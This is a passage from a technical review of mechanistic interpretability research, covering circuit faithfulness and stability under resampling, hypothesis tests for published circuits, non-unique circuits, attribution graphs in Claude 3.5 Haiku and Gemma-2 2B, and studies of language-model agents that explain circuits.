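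The ablation method can determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know how the model works. One such model calculates what proportion of the tokens so far are "x", and one of its connections carries only the tokens' positions. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the connection's value with one from another prompt changes nothing, and the correct circuit excludes the connection. Replacing the value with zero removes the position information, so the correct circuit must include the connection. An earlier study had penalized three automatic methods for missing such connections. When Miller and colleagues compared each method's results with the circuit that was correct for the type of ablation it used, all three methods had recovered that circuit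 perfectly.

### Circuits found on resampled prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied how much a circuit changes when researchers repeat the search. They mainly used EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). Like Haklay and colleagues' method, it estimates a connection's effect from the change in its value and the sensitivity of the model's answer to that value. EAP-IG averages this sensitivity over several steps between the clean and the corrupted prompt. The connections with the highest scores across the dataset form the circuit.

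Méloux and colleagues varied the data in three ways. They made 100 resampled datasets by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so that each repeated some prompts and left out others. They also generated new datasets for the same task and paraphrased the prompts. The table gives the average overlap between pairs of the resulting circuits, again measured as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either.

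| Task | Model | Resampled | New dataset | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
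| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |

Across the five rows with all three figures, the average overlap is 0.43 for resampled prompts, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. If two circuits are the same size, an overlap of 0.80 means they share 89% of their connections, and 0.43 means they share 60%.

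Most of a circuit's connections survived paraphrasing, which is encouraging. Resampling the same prompts altered the circuits most, although it ought to be the mildest of the three changes. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism holds up under changes in wording while individual connections vary with the sample. However, the circuits also differed in quality. In Llama-3.2-1B, the IOI circuits from resampled data failed to match the model's prediction on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for those from new datasets. The two conditions may therefore have differed in more than the choice of prompts, so it's risky to conclude that wording matters less than sampling.

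Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. Of the eight rows, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets that standard, with every search returning the same circuit.

#### Changed settings

Changing the settings of EAP-IG while keeping the data fixed could replace most of a circuit. For the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions that differed in how they combined scores across prompts and in what they used as replacement values found circuits of 28 and 10 connections. The circuits disagreed with the model on 19% and 20% of prompts, but had only three connections in common.

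The IOI results for the same model look just as unstable, with two circuits sharing only one connection, but they are weaker evidence. Those circuits had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on about 70% to 80% of prompts, so they may differ because none of them captures the mechanism.

Some connections still appeared far more often than others. Across 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, found using many combinations of settings, only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared. The most common was in 91.5% of the circuits, and the fiftieth most common was in 49.4%. A researcher who ran only one search would probably find several of the recurring connections but couldn't tell which ones they were.

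#### Variation between single prompts

The approximation causes only some of this instability. For each prompt, Méloux and colleagues also calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. With the faster approximation, it often exceeded the average.

The exact figure gives a rough idea of how little one prompt reveals about a connection's typical effect. If the standard deviation is half the average, the standard error of an average over n independent prompts is

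0.5 ÷ √n

as a fraction of the true average. This is 50% for one prompt and 5% for 100. Even at 5%, a connection whose importance is close to the cut-off can enter or leave the circuit by chance, so the list of connections may change more than the estimates behind it.

### Hypothesis tests for published circuits

A faithfulness score is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

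- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence:** after researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what is left should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** every connection should be needed. Removing one should change the circuit's performance more than removing a connection that the researchers had added at random.

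They applied these tests to six circuits, two synthetic ones in models compiled with Tracr and four from trained models. One of the four, the induction circuit, continues a repeated sequence, such as "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", where the next token should be "ley". The percentages show how often each circuit outperformed its model, and the ideal is 50%.

| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
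|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Trained, 2 layers | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring completion | Trained, 4 layers | Fail (10%) | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail |

It is unclear whether the docstring circuit is minimal. Shi and colleagues list it as minimal in their main results but not in their appendix, where they find that fewer than half of its connections clearly matter.

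The synthetic circuits passed because a compiled model contains little besides its program, so nothing outside the circuit contributes and the circuit performs exactly as well as the model. In a trained model, many components outside the circuit make small contributions, so a circuit without them usually does slightly worse. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does worse than the model, regardless of the margin, so a circuit that did 1% worse on every prompt would fail completely.

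Passing the equivalence or independence test can also be weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit passes if the test finds no evidence against it. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

They also compared the circuits with random ones, which is a more useful test for imperfect circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits, even when the random ones contained 90% of the model's connections. This is good evidence that the published circuits are not arbitrary, although a random circuit of that size will usually lack at least one connection the task needs.

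The same circuits contain parts that the task doesn't need. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the IOI circuit and about 50% from the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness. So a connection's presence in a published circuit is weak evidence that the model needs it on the original prompts, and weaker evidence that the model needs it on others.

When Shi and colleagues deleted components by substituting values from altered prompts, deleting the entire model did less damage on the IOI and greater-than tasks than deleting the circuit alone. This didn't happen when they substituted zeros. They conclude that researchers can't judge a circuit only by the damage its removal causes.

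### Different circuits for the same task

Researchers can also search for a second circuit. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a method to select connections in GPT-2 small that can perform IOI when everything else is set to zero. They then ran it again with a penalty for choosing connections in the first circuit.

The two circuits contained 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both preferred the right name on 100% of prompts. They shared 96 of the 2,351 connections found in either circuit, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance. The overlap is very small, but it is about twice the roughly 46 connections that two random circuits of these sizes would share. Across all nine tasks they tried, the overlap between the two circuits ranged from 4.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit had an accuracy above 91%.

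The circuits also vary without the penalty. In 20 searches for IOI that left it out and started from different random values, 6,560 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 20 appeared in all of them. That number would be small even if the searches mostly agreed, since a connection with a 90% chance of appearing in each circuit would appear in all 20 only 12% of the time. But the circuits averaged 987 connections, so each of the 6,560 appeared in only about three of the 20 circuits on average.

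ACDC, which tests connections one at a time, also found different circuits depending on the order in which it visited the heads within a layer. EAP, the simpler version of EAP-IG, found a different circuit when only the names in the prompts were changed.

#### How much the circuits have to match

An accuracy of 100% is a weaker requirement than a faithfulness of 1, because a circuit gets a prompt right if it gives "Mary" a slightly higher probability than "John", even if the model's preference is far stronger. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters. Using another method, Edge Pruning, they compared circuits trained only to choose the right answer with circuits trained to match the model's probabilities for every next token. Training to match the probabilities raised the lowest overlap between two IOI circuits from 0.064 to 0.340, and between two docstring circuits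 from 0.109 to 0.344. A stricter requirement therefore removes some of the variation between circuits, but far from all of it.

It is also doubtful that the two IOI circuits are the separate, parallel mechanisms that Chen and colleagues suggest. When they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. The second circuit didn't maintain accuracy without the first, perhaps because it depends on the 96 connections they share or because other connections left in the model interfere with it. Circuits with different connections can also perform the same computation, as Makou and colleagues found.

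#### A circuit with three connections

The smallest IOI circuit that Chen and colleagues report has three connections: from the input to the first MLP layer, from that layer to the values of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. With everything else set to zero, this circuit scores the right name above the wrong one on 86.7% of prompts.

Head 10.7 is a Negative Name Mover, so it is surprising to find it in a circuit that favours "Mary". McDougall and colleagues found that the head lowers the score of whatever it reads from. The three-connection circuit leaves out everything that determines where the head reads, so it should read equally from every word. "John" occurs twice in the sentence and "Mary" once, so the head probably lowers the score of "John" more, which would explain why the circuit favours "Mary".

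If this explanation is right, the circuit gets the answer by counting names, while in the full model the same head attends to "Mary" and makes that answer less likely. The circuit should also behave differently from the full model on the altered prompts that Nainani and colleagues used. It should have no clear preference when both names occur twice and should choose "John" when "Mary" occurs three times, whereas GPT-2 small usually chooses "Mary" in both cases.

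Non-uniqueness weakens the inference from "this circuit suffices here" to "this is what the model uses everywhere". If many circuits give the right answers on the tested prompts, researchers can't tell from those prompts which circuit, if any, describes the model. The circuits may give different answers on other prompts, so a researcher who extends one of them to a new wording is partly guessing.

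Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues banned all three from the search, they found no good circuit for IOI as a whole, but they found good ones for each name order separately. Whether a connection looks indispensable can therefore depend on which prompts researchers pool.

#### Why few prompts leave many candidates

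Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for expecting many circuits. In a simplified form, suppose a circuit keeps s of a model's E components, and researchers can distinguish K different values of the logit difference on each prompt. On n prompts, there are at most Kⁿ possible sets of results. If the number of possible circuits is larger than that, at least two of them must give the same results:

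C(E, s) > Kⁿ

where C(E, s) is the number of ways to choose s components from E.

GPT-2 small has 156 components, counting heads and MLP layers, and there are about 3 × 10²⁹ ways to choose a circuit of 26 of them. If each prompt can give at most K = 100 distinguishable results, the result on a single prompt does little to identify a particular circuit. For any set of up to 14 prompts, at least two circuits must give the same result on every prompt.

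The argument shows that some circuits agree with each other, but Chen and colleagues assume that these circuits also agree with the model. They need a further condition to ensure that the circuits differ by more than a few parts. The stronger evidence that circuits are not unique is that Chen and colleagues found such circuits.

### What to look for beside a faithfulness score

A reader should first check how the researchers ablated the model, including which replacement values they used, whether they ablated components or connections, and how they treated token positions. The method should match the claim, so a circuit described as a set of connections needs a test that ablates connections. If a second reasonable method gives a very different score, readers shouldn't rely much on the first.

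The researchers should also report how much the scores vary across prompts, for example by giving the interquartile range and the worst cases. For IOI, they should report ABBA and BABA scores separately. Comparing the circuit with random circuits of the same size shows whether its score is unusual, and repeating the search on resampled data shows whether the same components appear again.

Researchers can run all of these checks on the original templates, so a circuit could pass every one and still fail on a paraphrase. To support a claim about the task in general, they also need to test the circuit on templates they didn't use to find it, score it in the same way, and compare it with the full model on the same prompts. They should include some templates where a rival explanation, such as counting names, predicts a different answer.

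## Attribution graphs, which describe one prompt at a time

An attribution graph explains a single output on a single prompt, so it avoids the problems of averaging over prompts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, introduced a method for building these graphs. A companion paper applied the method to nine behaviours of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

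One of the companion paper's prompts was "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model should complete with "Austin". A model could answer in two steps, by identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving the capital of Texas. The prompt doesn't mention Texas, so if features for Texas contribute to the answer, the model has probably taken the first step. Other researchers have since studied the same prompt in Gemma-2 2B.

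### How the graph is built

Ameisen and colleagues build a graph in five steps:

1. They train a transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLP layers using features that are easier to interpret than neurons. Their largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.
2. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and its normalization, which rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it. They hold both fixed at these values, and add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce as an error term. The result, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt.
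3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With attention and normalization fixed, the contributions to a feature simply add up.
4. They prune the graph, keeping the features and links with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.
5. They group features with related roles into supernodes, such as "Texas", or "say Austin" for features that promote the word "Austin".

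In a simplified Dallas graph, one path would lead from the word "Dallas" through the "Texas" supernode to "say Austin", and another would start from the word "capital".

### Which parts depend on the prompt

The contribution of feature s to feature t is

contribution = activation of s × weight from s to t

Both factors can change with the prompt. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature at the word "Dallas" has an activation of 5, and one attention head carries its signal to the final "is". The head's attention to "Dallas" is 0.3, and the rest of the weight is a factor of 2, so the contribution is 5 × 0.3 × 2 = 3. If rewording the question reduced the attention to 0.1, the contribution would fall to 1, but the original graph would still show 3.

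*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which uses a similar method, describes the model as locally linear around its input when these values are fixed. Ameisen and colleagues compare their local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that matches a curve at one point and departs from it further away.

Most parts of the graph depend on the prompt in some way:

| Part of the graph | What it depends on | What may change on another prompt |
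|---|---|---|
| Features | Which ones are active on this prompt | Other features may be active |
| Links | Activations, attention and normalization in this run | Contributions may grow, shrink or disappear |
| Error term | What the transcoder missed on this prompt | The transcoder may miss more or less |
| Pruning | Influence on this output | A discarded feature may matter |
| Supernodes | What the features have in common here | The features may belong in different groups |

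Supernodes depend on the prompt, but their labels sound general, so this is easy to overlook. To explain how a model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues put one feature in the "Michael Jordan" supernode even though it responds more strongly to the word "synergy". That grouping is reasonable for this prompt, but the label would be wrong as a general description of the feature.

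Some of the weights are the same on every prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) separated contributions into a part that depends on the input and a fixed part that researchers can calculate from the weights alone. Ameisen and colleagues found the fixed part hard to interpret, because features that are never active together can still have large weights between them. The fixed part also omits the signals that attention heads carry.

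The local replacement model may also work differently from the original on the prompt itself, despite giving the same output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. Predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later and much worse for effects many layers later.

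### What the graph leaves out

An attribution graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why an attention head read from the first word. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". Haiku's graph links the earlier "Sally" to the answer "Sally", but doesn't explain how the model selected that word. In simpler models, this happens because heads attend to the word that followed "Aunt" earlier.

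An attribution graph can leave out why attention heads read from one token rather than another. On the Dallas prompt, the graph could show information about Texas reaching the final "is", but not why the heads there read from "Dallas". This omission would be serious for IOI, because a graph could show a copy of "Mary" reaching the output, but not why the Name Movers didn't attend to "John". ACC++ also traces single prompts, but it explains why heads attend where they do.

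The graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. On a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive and so don't appear in the graph. To identify them and explain the answer, Ameisen and colleagues had to compare prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

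Ameisen and colleagues say they focused on case studies where attention wasn't central to the computation. In many other cases, the missing attention made their graphs "essentially useless". The prompts behind the published graphs are therefore not a representative sample, and we can't infer from them how often the method works.

### What Anthropic checked on other prompts

Ameisen and colleagues present their graphs as descriptions of particular prompts, in contrast to earlier research on circuits for whole tasks. For example, Haiku's graph for "calc: 36+59=" has separate paths for the last digit of the answer and its approximate size. In this case, they also examined the features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the connections between features followed a more general version of the same pattern.

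The extra prompts also exposed mistakes in their labels. Based on examples from ordinary text, they had labelled one feature as responding to sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the first fits 37 + 58. However, all 10,000 prompts have the same format, so this check varies the numbers but not the wording.

In another check, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve differently worded prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. A "say during" supernode from one graph would therefore leave out features that do the same job on other prompts.

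The same may be true of "say Austin". If a different sentence about Texas activated other "say Austin" features, comparing the two graphs feature by feature would make the mechanism look less general than it is. Comparing supernodes would avoid this, but only if researchers grouped the features consistently. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to study how well mechanisms generalize across prompts.

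### Probe prompting

An experienced researcher needs an hour or two to annotate one graph, which discourages checking many prompts. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) describes a faster method that labels features by how they respond to several prompts. For the Dallas graph in Gemma-2 2B, a language model wrote five probe prompts, including "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". Fixed rules then assigned each feature one of four roles, depending on whether it responded to one word, a few related words, most of the prompt, or the position just before a particular word.

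One feature shows why the extra prompts help. On the Dallas prompt, it is active on the final "is", so a researcher might conclude that it detects that word. On a probe that ends "for a state is the capital city", it is most active on "the", just before "capital". Birardi and Paulo label it "Say (capital)". This label is better than "is" but still approximate, because the feature is also active before "Austin" in "The capital city of Texas is Austin". It may promote anything to do with capitals, including their names.

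Birardi and Paulo varied the wording of the probes but deliberately kept them close to the original prompt in structure and length. The probes are meant to label the features, so they don't test whether the path through Texas also explains the answer to a reworded question.

#### Swapping one state for another

Birardi and Paulo tested their labels by trying to change the model's answer. On a prompt about a city in Indiana, for example, they suppressed the features labelled for Indiana and its capital and amplified the corresponding features from another state's graph. If the labels are right, the model should name the other state's capital.

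With Texas as the target, this produced "Austin" for 40 of the 49 other states. Features that people had labelled in the Dallas graph produced it for 38 of the 49, almost as many, while random features never did. This is good evidence that the labelled features' effect isn't limited to the Dallas prompt, but extends to prompts about many other cities.

The table shows the results for all pairs of states and for three other kinds of question:

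| The prompt asks for | Pairs | Success with labelled features | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| The author of a book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| The founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| The first name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These are best-case figures. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of the city, state and capital features (or their equivalents), searched for a better strength when the default failed, and counted the best result. They did the same for the random features, so the comparison is fair. But the best single combination for capitals, at the default strength, succeeded on only 43.6% of pairs.

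Within each kind of question, the swaps change only the entities, not the wording. They also show what the features can do when a researcher amplifies them, which may differ from what the features do when the model answers normally.

#### Early and late layers

An early comparison of the Dallas graph with one for Oakland, whose state capital is Sacramento, found that 80% to 92% of the features overlapped in the first two layers, compared with 0% to 50% in the late layers. Neither the "say Austin" supernode nor the "say Sacramento" supernode had a counterpart in the other graph.

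This is what one would expect from these two prompts, which share every word except the name of the city. Early features mostly respond to the words in the prompt, while late ones promote the answer, which differs between the two. A paraphrase with the same answer might produce the opposite pattern, with different early features and similar late ones, so this result may not mean that early features are generally more likely to carry over to other prompts.

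### One hundred graphs from one template

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) automated the grouping step more directly. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini describe each feature from examples of text that activate it, and then sort the descriptions into supernodes. This cost about five cents for a heavily pruned graph.

Patel and colleagues applied the pipeline to 100 two-step questions in Gemma-2 2B and looked for a supernode representing the intermediate step, which is Texas in the Dallas example. The pipeline found one for 97 of the questions. When they examined the other three, they found that it had missed relevant features in two of the graphs, and that the third had no relevant features left after pruning.

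All 100 prompts used one template, "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", with the place varied and "state" replaced by "country" in half of them. The result is strong evidence that these features appear for many places, but the prompts provide only one sample of wording.

Patel and colleagues also gave GPT-5 mini the prompt and Gemma's three most likely answers when it grouped the features. GPT-5 mini presumably learned in training that Dallas is in Texas, so it might have put features with ambiguous descriptions into a Texas group. Its instructions were to take names only from the descriptions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The better evidence is that suppressing the supernodes lowered the probability of the correct answer and amplifying them raised it.

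This happened even on prompts that Gemma answered wrongly. The model can have features for the right state without naming its capital, so a "Texas" supernode in a graph doesn't show that the model completed both steps.

Patel and colleagues also annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia passages, which vary in wording and subject. A second language model rated how interesting each graph was, and the researchers reviewed ten and found two worth presenting. They didn't use the graphs to test one mechanism on many prompts. In one of the two they presented, Gemma completes "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features related to rivers are active, although the passage doesn't mention water, and Gemma goes on to write "Fork of the Flathead River".

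Patel and colleagues suggest that Gemma was planning ahead. But "North Fork" is a common river name and highways often follow rivers, so the features might be active without any plan for the later words. Prompts in which "North Fork" refers to a town or a road would help distinguish these explanations.

### Patterns across many graphs

In a 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues ask how to combine many graphs into a more global picture of a model's circuits. One approach is to count motifs, which are small patterns of connections. The most common example is the feedforward loop, where A contributes to C both directly and through B. In the Dallas graph, "Texas" might promote the answer "Austin" both directly and through "say Austin".

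An informal count covered 99 public attribution graphs from tasks including arithmetic, code and factual recall. Feedforward loops were more common in every one of these graphs than in random graphs with similar numbers of connections. The prompts used to make the graphs differed in wording, entities and task, so they were more varied than those in the other two studies.

However, a motif count ignores what the features represent. Two prompts could both produce many feedforward loops even if the model uses unrelated features to answer them. The loops may also be common because a transformer feature that adds to the residual stream can affect many later features both directly and through other features. The count is evidence about the general shape of these graphs, but it provides little evidence that the model uses the mechanism in the Dallas graph on other questions.

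### Graphs as hypotheses

Researchers can publish a graph of one prompt without overgeneralizing. Ameisen and colleagues use graphs to generate hypotheses, which they test by changing features in the original model. Patel and colleagues also treat the method as a source of hypotheses. They note that evidence of planning in poetry first came from attribution graphs and steering, but that fully characterizing it required dedicated follow-up studies.

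This is a good defence of the method, but changing features on the original prompt tests only the claim about that prompt. A researcher, or an agent that queries the graph, makes a mistake if they summarize the result without saying that it was tested only on that prompt.

Writers can easily drop the condition that an attribution graph describes one prompt. "On this prompt, features for Texas contributed to the answer Austin" can become "The model finds a state's capital by first recalling the state". Patel and colleagues describe the Dallas circuit in roughly the second way, as one that answers such queries by recalling the state and then its capital. Their results support that description for many places in Gemma-2 2B, but only in one sentence frame.

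A natural next test is "Dallas is in a state whose capital is". In the original prompt, "capital" comes before "Dallas", so the model can start working out the capital at "Dallas". With the order reversed, the model might still identify Texas as an intermediate step, but it would have to combine the state with the question at a later word, and the attention patterns in the original graph couldn't show how.

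## Controlled tests of agents that explain circuits

Several research teams have used language-model agents for part of circuit analysis, and a common worry is that the agents rarely check how widely their findings apply. An agent might assign a role to a component without running any causal test, perhaps because the component's attention pattern looks suggestive. It then lacks solid evidence even for the prompts it has seen. Another agent might run a good causal test, but only on the prompts supplied with the task, which gives it evidence about those prompts but none about paraphrases or ordinary text.

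An agent can test its explanation on new prompts but skip causal tests, or do the reverse. For example, it might write new prompts but only look at where a head attends on them. Controlled studies have measured skipped causal tests much better than skipped tests on new prompts.

### Circuits with known roles

To score an agent's explanation, researchers need to know what each component does. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used small transformers made from short programs, so they knew each component's role. They took 84 models from InterpBench, an existing collection. Its makers had compiled each program into a transformer with Tracr, then retrained the model so that its weights looked more natural while its components kept their roles. Khan and colleagues call these models semi-synthetic.

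Khan and colleagues traced 163 components to the program steps that the components carry out. The programs perform simple tasks on short sequences, such as sorting them or flagging spam words. The team left out two IOI models from the same collection because an agent might already know the IOI circuit.

An agent receives a few examples of a model's inputs and outputs and a list of the components in its circuit. It has to give each component one of five role labels, describe what the component does, and describe the task as a whole. Khan and colleagues built an agent for this called HyVE, which works on one component at a time:

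1. **Observe.** The agent writes and runs code to inspect attention patterns or activations, without changing anything.
2. **Hypothesize.** It proposes what the component computes and which tokens it uses.
3. **Validate.** It designs a causal experiment, runs it, and decides whether the result supports the hypothesis. If not, it returns to step 2, with a limit of three hypotheses per component.

One of the models outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so the sequence "c x a" gives 0, 1/2 and 1/3. The agent saw that the first MLP layer's output for "x" was very different from its output for other tokens, and hypothesized that this layer detects "x". It then replaced the layer's output for an "x" with its output for another token, and vice versa. The model's answer changed almost as much as if the token itself had changed, which supports the hypothesis.

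Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models:

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of validation plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

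The label scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent could get 64% of the labels right without running the model. Of the 120 MLP layers, 72 are "mappers", which transform the value at each position. Of the 43 attention heads, 32 are "aggregators", which summarize several positions. An agent that called every MLP layer a mapper and every head an aggregator would be right 104 times out of 163. The descriptions are a harder test. A partly correct description earns 0.5, and the best agent averaged only 0.59.

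#### Whether the experiments test the hypotheses

For the last row of the table, two people rated whether each planned experiment would test the agent's hypothesis. A plan scored 2 if it directly tested the main prediction and 0 if it didn't test the hypothesis at all. GPT-5.4's plans scored highest, but nearly half of its code failed to run, so many of those plans produced no evidence.

These ratings cover only 17 components, and the two raters often disagreed (their agreement was 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). When two language models rated the plans for the whole benchmark, they ranked the four agents in the same order, which makes the ranking more believable than the exact scores.

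In the model that computes fractions, the agent hypothesized that an attention head reads the "x" signals from earlier positions and writes the running fraction. It planned to ablate the head on sequences with different fractions and see how the output changed. This could show that the output depends on the head, but not how the head obtains the fraction. One agent wrongly described the same head as attending mostly to "x" tokens, when it attends evenly to all the tokens so far and averages their signals. Ablating the head would damage the output under either description.

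An agent could earn full marks for soundness without trying any unusual input. HyVE's instructions require a causal intervention, but they don't require inputs that differ from the examples. The agent can write its own sequences, and for the fraction model it planned to vary them. But these models process short sequences from small vocabularies, not ordinary text, so there are no paraphrases to try. The benchmark therefore can't show whether an agent would check a finding on other wordings.

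Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE without its validation step, which uses causal tests. The share of correct task descriptions fell by 14 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but by only 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen.

#### Claude Code without prescribed steps

HyVE runs causal tests because its workflow requires them. To see what an agent does without prescribed steps, Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It received the same information as HyVE.

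| What Claude Code did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran a causal intervention | 15 |
| Relied only on observation | 12 |
| Inferred the task from the examples without loading the model | 4 |

Claude Code therefore explained the circuit without a causal test in 16 of 31 cases, or 52%. With so few cases, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, and the result comes from one coding agent running on one model. It is still good evidence that an agent left to choose its own method often skips causal tests.

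HyVE gave better labels and component descriptions on these tasks, but the two systems were equally accurate at describing the task, each scoring 0.767. This can happen because the task can often be inferred from the examples alone. Anyone who sees that "c x a" gives 0, 1/2 and 1/3 might guess that the model computes a running fraction. HyVE also instructs its agent to trust the examples over the mechanism it has found if the two conflict.

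Khan and colleagues sorted the cases by whether Claude Code intervened, not by which inputs it used, so their counts don't show how often it tested new prompts. Some of the 15 interventions may have used only the supplied examples, and some of the 12 observational analyses may have used other inputs.

#### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B, which can complete sums such as "12+30+45=". Earlier researchers had found a circuit for this task. Khan and colleagues selected ten components, including four that look relevant but have little effect when removed individually. For one of these, the last MLP layer, they converted the output directly into token scores and found the right answer in the top five on 57% of prompts. But removing the layer lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

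| Agent's model | Correct roles | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated a signal that correlated with the answer as evidence that the component caused the answer. It had narrowly scored best for role descriptions on the semi-synthetic circuits, so results there were a poor predictor of its performance here. Ten components from one circuit are a small sample, but the difference between one correct role and eight is still large enough to matter.

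Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better partly because it acted on failed tests. It first hypothesized that head 16.1 was one of the main heads carrying the third number, and ablated it. Accuracy didn't fall, so the agent proposed that the head was a backup. It then ablated the head together with two others that carry the same number, and accuracy fell further, as the new hypothesis predicted.

The reference roles in this case study are known to be correct for only one prompt format. Khan and colleagues worked them out on 99 prompts of the form "A+B+C=", all of which the model answered correctly. In their reference, head 15.13 carries the second number to the end of the prompt. An agent that reported this role would get full marks whether or not the head does the same in "What is 12 plus 30 plus 45?"

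### An agent that wrote its own prompts

Haklay and colleagues' agent is the best counterexample to the claim that agents don't look beyond the prompts they receive. It runs on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, and starts with 20 prompts for a task. In each round, it interprets the latest results, proposes several hypotheses and chooses the next experiments. Haklay and colleagues ran it on six published circuits, where it averaged 14.2 tool calls per component over 4.5 rounds.

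For IOI, the agent wrote new prompts to decide between hypotheses. It used "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" to test whether a head's behaviour depended on somebody giving something, and "The company and the client discussed terms. The company sent a proposal to" to test whether the sentence had to be about people.

Another of the agent's prompts begins "David and Lisa met David's friend" and continues with Lisa giving something. Both names occur twice, as in Nainani and colleagues' DoubleIO prompts, so the agent came up with a test that could reveal a real limit of the published explanation.

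However, the agent's instructions told it to run experiments "on new prompts that are not part of your original dataset", and later repeated this. The notes for its patching tool also recommended trying several variations of a prompt. The study therefore shows that an agent can write useful new prompts when told to, but not that it would do so without being told. It may not, since in Khan and colleagues' comparison, Claude Code ran causal tests in only about half of cases when no workflow required them.

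#### How far the new prompts went

One round of the agent's work on Name Mover 9.9 shows the limits of such checks. The agent tried three sentences with other verbs and two with the names in a different order. On these sentences, it only observed where the head attended and which words the head's output favoured. It also planned a patching test, but the stated purpose was to confirm the head's causal role, not to try other wordings.

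Three sentences is also a very small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random and the head had behaved as expected on all three, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 63%.

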